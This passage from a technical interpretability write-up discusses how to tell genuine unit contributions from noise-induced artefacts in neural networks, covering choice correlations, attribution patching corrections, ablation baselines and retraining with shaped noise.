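An experimenter could separate these causes by training two copies of GPT-2 small from the same starting weights, one with Gaussian noise on some of its embeddings, and then tracing both copies with noise and with swapped words. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the two tracing methods should agree better in the copy trained with noise. If the missing information is the main cause, they should disagree about equally in both copies. The experimenter would have to compare the methods within each copy, because training with noise may also change which heads do the task.

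## How can an experimenter tell an artefact from a real contribution?

A unit can have a high choice correlation under test-only noise because it contributes to the noise-free decision, because its own noise is large, or because the noise reaches the output through a connection that ordinary inputs never use. No single test separates these cases, so an experimenter has to combine several. Researchers use some of these tests for related problems but apparently haven't tried most of them on choice correlations.

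A readout with three units, A, B and S, shows what each test can detect. A and B come from the two-unit example. Each has a signal slope of 1 and a weight of 0.5 after training without noise, with noise of 1 for A and 3 for B. S is silent on every real image but has a leftover weight of 0.8, and the experimenter adds noise of 1 to its output.

| Measurement | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice correlation | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
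| Choice correlation with all noise ten times smaller | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Choice correlation with the noise of A and B swapped | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Weight from regressing the decision on all units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight multiplied by signal slope | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of the response lost in noise-free ablation | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last row is the reference. With the noise off, fixing A or B at its average removes half of the network's response to a change in the image, and fixing S has no effect. But B has by far the highest choice correlation, followed by S and then A.

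### Shrinking the noise

In this test, the experimenter measures the choice correlations, then repeatedly halves the noise and measures again until the values stop changing. The final values should match the correlations calculated from the gradient and the noise covariance. If the original values differ from the final ones, the original noise was large enough to change how the network responds.

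The test detects off-distribution effects that depend on the size of the noise. It misses both errors in the table, because correlations in a linear readout are the same at any noise level. Rounding can also erase very small noise in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, where the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart.

The way the correlations change is informative too. Let H be the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient for one unit changes with the activity of another. Noise ε then moves the decision variable by approximately

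g·ε + ½εᵀHε

For Gaussian noise, the second-order term has no covariance with any unit's noise, but it adds ½tr(HΣHΣ) to the variance of the decision variable, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It therefore lowers every unit's correlation by the same factor and does not change the ranking. With a single unit, a gradient of 1 and a second derivative of 1, the correlation is 0.82 at a noise level of 1 and 0.998 at 0.1. If the ranking changes by more than sampling error as the noise shrinks, terms of third or higher order must be responsible.

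### How far to trust the gradient

The gradient is a good benchmark only for small changes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how badly it can fail for larger ones. They studied attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in a component's activity, δ, to estimate the effect of replacing that activity. Attribution patching needs one backward pass for all components, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each.

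Their correction adds the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ. Calculating this term for one component takes one more backward pass and doesn't require building all of H. If the change is large, the method can also divide it into several steps and recalculate both terms at each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects.

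| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In Pythia-410M, the change was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, but taking smaller steps fixed this. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed above 40 per cent even after correction, so an experimenter would have to measure the effects directly in that case.

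Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Checking that the noisy unit stays in a range where it responds linearly is therefore not enough, because the later layers matter more.

The ratio of the second-order term to the gradient estimate can indicate that the estimate is unreliable before the experimenter measures the component's effect directly. In Pythia-410M, a ratio threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components, which included 89 per cent of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large, so the ratio is better for choosing which components to check than for rejecting results.

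More data does not necessarily remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on one prompt had the same sign, and that the same components tended to have similar errors on other prompts. They measured the effects of 256 neurons per layer exactly and used the median error in a representative sample of them to correct the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates. Corrections learned from a few prompts also reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79 per cent. An experimenter who compares choice correlations with gradients should therefore measure the effects of a sample of units exactly, including some with small estimates.

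Both studies replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of adding random noise. The second-order correction also assumes a smooth network. For a rectifier well below its threshold, the gradient and second derivative are both zero, so a single corrected step still predicts no effect even if the noise would switch the rectifier on.

### Regressing on all the units

Regressing the decision variable on all the units separates a unit's weight from the size of its noise and from noise it shares with others. In the three-unit readout, this removes B's lead. It also gives a weight of zero to unit U, which correlated with the decision only through noise it shared with A.

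In a linear readout, the experimenter could look up the weights. Regression is more useful in the middle of a deep network, where it estimates the average gradient over the noisy trials. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives the corresponding result for Gaussian noise on a model's inputs. It relates the smoothed gradient to the covariance between the noisy inputs and the output, and to the closest linear approximation of the model.

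The regression cannot show that S is an artefact, because S really does have a weight of 0.8. The method also needs more trials than units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, and later layers add noise of standard deviation 1 to the decision variable. With 11,000 trials, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.02. If all the noise instead enters at 100 units in an earlier layer and passes through linear connections, the 1,000 units vary in at most 100 independent directions, so no number of trials can determine their separate weights.

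### Weight multiplied by natural variation

The experimenter can expose S by multiplying each unit's weight, or its gradient in a deep network, by how much the unit varies across real inputs. S never varies, so its product is zero. A unit that is always on at the same level, like K in the earlier example, also gets a product of zero.

Which natural variation to use depends on the question. The signal slope measures variation along the dog–cat scale. The standard deviation across all photographs would also include variation due to brightness or background. A unit that responds only to the background could therefore have a large product, even though it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs.

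Researchers already apply a version of this idea to the connections inside language models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, reports that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. Researchers can use statistics on joint activity to reduce the estimated importance of such connections. The Transformer Circuits Thread also distinguishes a weight's "effectiveness", an estimate of how much it affects the function the model computes, from its "helpfulness", the change in the model's error when that weight alone is ablated. A weight can be effective without being helpful, just as a unit can move decisions in the wrong direction.

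The product can miss units that are rarely needed. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. In a deep network, the gradient may also be zero on the test image even though a larger natural change in the unit would alter the answer.

### Keeping units within their natural range

Another way to expose S is to hold it at zero, its only natural value, while the noise in A and B continues. The variance of the decision variable falls by 20 per cent, the part that came from S. B would still have a correlation of 0.95, so this test doesn't detect B's advantage from larger noise.

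Liu and Chen used a more general version to identify cases where a patch works by activating the silent units they had planted. They recorded the range of each neuron's activations in later layers on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2 per cent of values. They then repeated the patched run with every neuron kept within its range and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared.

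The test's score is the probability that it rates a patch that succeeded through planted units above one that succeeded without them, so guessing would score 0.5. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted units pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when the planted effect was spread over many neurons that each stayed within range. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

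Measuring the distance between patched and natural activity did not work as a substitute. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted unit, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. A noise experiment could therefore pass a distance check and still involve silent units.

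Natural values for single units don't guarantee a natural combination either. Grant and colleagues describe two units whose joint activity always lies within a circle of radius r. If a patch takes the first unit's activity from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r), the combination is (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. Confining each unit to its natural range would not prevent this.

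### Reassigning the noise and repeating the training

Swapping the noise levels of A and B in the readout trained without noise also swaps their choice correlations, so the noise determined their ranking. In a readout trained with noise of 1 in A and 3 in B, A ranks first both before and after the swap because its weight is nine times B's.

With independent noise, swapping the noise levels also recovers the ratio of A's weight to B's. This is the square root of the product of two ratios, A's correlation to B's before the swap and after it. In the readout trained without noise, these ratios are 1/3 and 3, which gives a weight ratio of 1. In the readout trained with noise, they are 3 and 27, which gives 9. A large layer needs many random assignments of the noise levels instead of one swap. The test is a proposal, and it can't expose S, which has a correlation of 0.45 under both assignments.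 It also works less directly with dropout, since the noise depends on each unit's activity, although the experimenter could vary the dropout rate between units.

Repeating the training from different random starting weights shows what the initialisation contributed. S's leftover weight would be positive in some runs and negative in others, so its average signed correlation would be near zero even if its correlation were large in each run. Units in separately trained networks don't correspond, but the experimenter can compare groups of units, such as silent and active ones, or keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the later ones, so that each unit in the fixed layers is the same in every run.

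### What does ablation measure?

The reference measurement is also imperfect, because removing a unit means replacing its activity with something else, and researchers disagree about what to use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes earlier studies that used Gaussian noise, zeros or averages, and proposes using the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected error. This constant equals the unit's average in a linear readout that answers perfectly, but in other networks the two can differ, and so can the unit rankings they produce.

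Any replacement also disturbs the later layers, which might react to the size of the disturbance as well as to the lost information. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this with image classifiers. They ablated a block by replacing its output with the average, and recorded the resulting change in activity. For comparison, they shuffled that change among the block's channels and added the shuffled version instead. This disturbance had the same size and entered at the same place, but was no longer related to what the block had computed.

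In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. Shuffled versions of that ablation lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the drop is little evidence that the block's content matters. Over all 12 blocks, the difference between real and shuffled ablation averaged only 0.016 points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version, so the comparison can detect lost information.

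MambaVision's blocks may still carry information that matters. A single ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small, which leaves little room for a difference. The share of the damage that depended on content was about as large as in Swin-T, a third classifier. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six of MambaVision's attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate effects. Shuffled disturbances that kept the alignment between blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points.

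Ablating one unit at a time can understate what several units do together. This matters when comparing networks trained with and without dropout, because dropout seems to encourage several units to carry the same information. The experimenter should ablate groups as well as single units in both networks.

The shuffled comparison needs several draws. In Swin-T's first block, real ablation appeared to do 1.65 points more damage when compared with one shuffle, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. The comparison also controls only for the size and place of the disturbance. If later layers happen to be especially sensitive in the direction of the real change, an experimenter will mistake that sensitivity for an effect of content. A single unit has no channels to shuffle, so the closest equivalent would be to apply the same change in activity to other randomly chosen units in the layer,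 which Kousar and Zia did not test.

### The full crossed design

An experimenter could use a crossed design, training networks with and without noise and testing each one under both conditions. Kolesnikov and Semenova did part of this with their digit classifiers, but they measured only accuracy. An experimenter would also need to rank the units.

It extends the paired experiment proposed earlier, in which two networks start from the same weights and only one trains with noise. Both should also see the training examples in the same order, and both get the same three measurements:

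- choice correlations and regression weights, with the noise on
- the gradient multiplied by natural variation, with the noise off
- ablation of single units and groups, with the noise off and again with it on

As before, the comparison should be between measurements within a network. For the three-unit readout, the theory predicts the following results.

| Training | Unit | Squared choice correlation | Share of the response lost in noise-free ablation |
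|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | A | 8% | 50% |
| Without noise | B | 72% | 50% |
| Without noise | S | 20% | 0% |
| With the test noise | A | 90% | 90% |
| With the test noise | B | 10% | 10% |
| With the test noise | S | 0% | 0% |

If the two rankings disagree after training without noise but agree after training with it, the disagreement probably comes from weights that had not adapted to the noise, including leftover weights. If the rankings disagree in both networks, shared noise or units specialised for other inputs are more likely causes. To find units that only cancel noise, the experimenter needs to ablate units with the noise on.

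The full design is still a proposal, and it would take a lot of compute for a large language model because it requires many pairs of training runs. Kousar and Zia could not check how their results varied between training runs even for image classifiers, because the developers had released only one trained model of each size.

### Partial retraining with shaped noise

Retraining only part of the network would take less computation. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network to classify pictures of clothing. They then froze every layer up to and including the one that would receive the noise, and retrained the later layers on ordinary images with the noise on. They also retrained one version in the same way without noise, which separates the effect of the noise from the effect of extra training.

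This procedure suits a study of individual units because the frozen units respond to images exactly as before, and only the later layers' use of them can change. An experimenter could therefore compare the same noisy-layer unit's choice correlation before and after retraining.

Preble and colleagues also tested noise with a realistic covariance. They ran the network on ordinary images and on altered copies, for example with motion blur, and calculated the covariance of the differences in activity. Gaussian noise with this covariance varies most in the directions in which these alterations move the activity. They compared it with noise that kept each unit's variance but not the correlations between units, and with independent noise of equal variance in every unit. All three had the same average variance per unit.

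The table shows accuracy on altered test images, averaged over ten networks with different starting weights. For each kind of alteration, the shaped noise came from the same kind of alteration in the training images.

| Change to the image | Shaped noise | Own variances, no correlations | Equal independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
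| Black square over part of the image | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Under motion blur, unstructured noise gave no benefit over retraining without noise, while shaped noise more than doubled the accuracy. Both kinds of noise had the same average size, so the difference came from the correlations in the noise. Under elastic distortion, however, no kind of noise helped. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

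Noise shaped by one kind of image change usually gave little or no protection against another, although there was some transfer between related changes, such as snow and brightness. The later layers seem to have adapted to particular directions of variation rather than to noise in general. This suggests that the ranking of units by choice correlation could depend on which image change shapes the noise, so it would be sensible to try several.

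Shaped noise has another advantage in networks with rectifiers. A unit that is silent on both the original and the altered images has no differences in activity, so it receives almost no noise, and S would hardly vary. But the noise is strongly correlated across units by design, so ordinary choice correlations would partly reflect this shared noise, and the regression could not easily separate units that vary together.

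Preble and colleagues measured robustness to altered images, not choice correlations, and their network used a smooth activation function instead of rectifiers. A researcher could extend their experiment to individual units by showing each retrained network the same unaltered image many times with the noise on. The resulting choice correlations could then be compared with the effects of ablating the frozen layer's units with the noise off.
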